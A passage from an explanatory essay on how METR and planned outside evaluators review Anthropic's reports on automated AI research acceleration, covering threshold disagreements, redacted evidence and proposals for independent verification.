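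METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy seemed to have been crossed. Publishing this disagreement shows that METR was not just approving the company's account, though it doesn't prove that METR is right.

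Outside reviews differ in how much readers must take on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a February report in which Anthropic relied heavily on evidence it had not published. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

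Auditors also rely on records that shareholders never see, but they follow published standards for testing the accounts. There is no agreed standard for establishing that a company's research has accelerated, so METR's conclusion is an informed opinion rather than assurance in the accountants' sense. Anthropic could make the conclusion easier to trust, without publishing its secrets, by giving a second independent team the same evidence and letting both teams publish their estimates. If the teams did not confer beforehand, a large difference between their estimates would show readers how much the results depended on interpretation.

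Outsiders can already check part of the benchmark result by testing the models Anthropic has released. Mowshowitz reports that including the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The higher estimate depends partly on models that outsiders can't test, but the estimated acceleration was substantial even without them.

### Anthropic's promised report and outside evaluators

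NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that McCandlish, who is responsible for applying Anthropic's safety policy, promised the company's own analysis of its speed of progress "in the coming weeks". He said in his statement of 5 November that the analysis would include where Anthropic stands in relation to that policy. Readers could then compare two interpretations of much the same evidence, although one would come from the company under review.

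Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements, according to Raj. McCandlish described METR's investigation as separate from this arrangement. To check the index, the evaluators would need to draw their own random sample of the work and rate it before seeing the levels Claude assigned. If they only watched Anthropic run its usual method, they could confirm that Anthropic followed it, but not that Claude leads 26% of the work.
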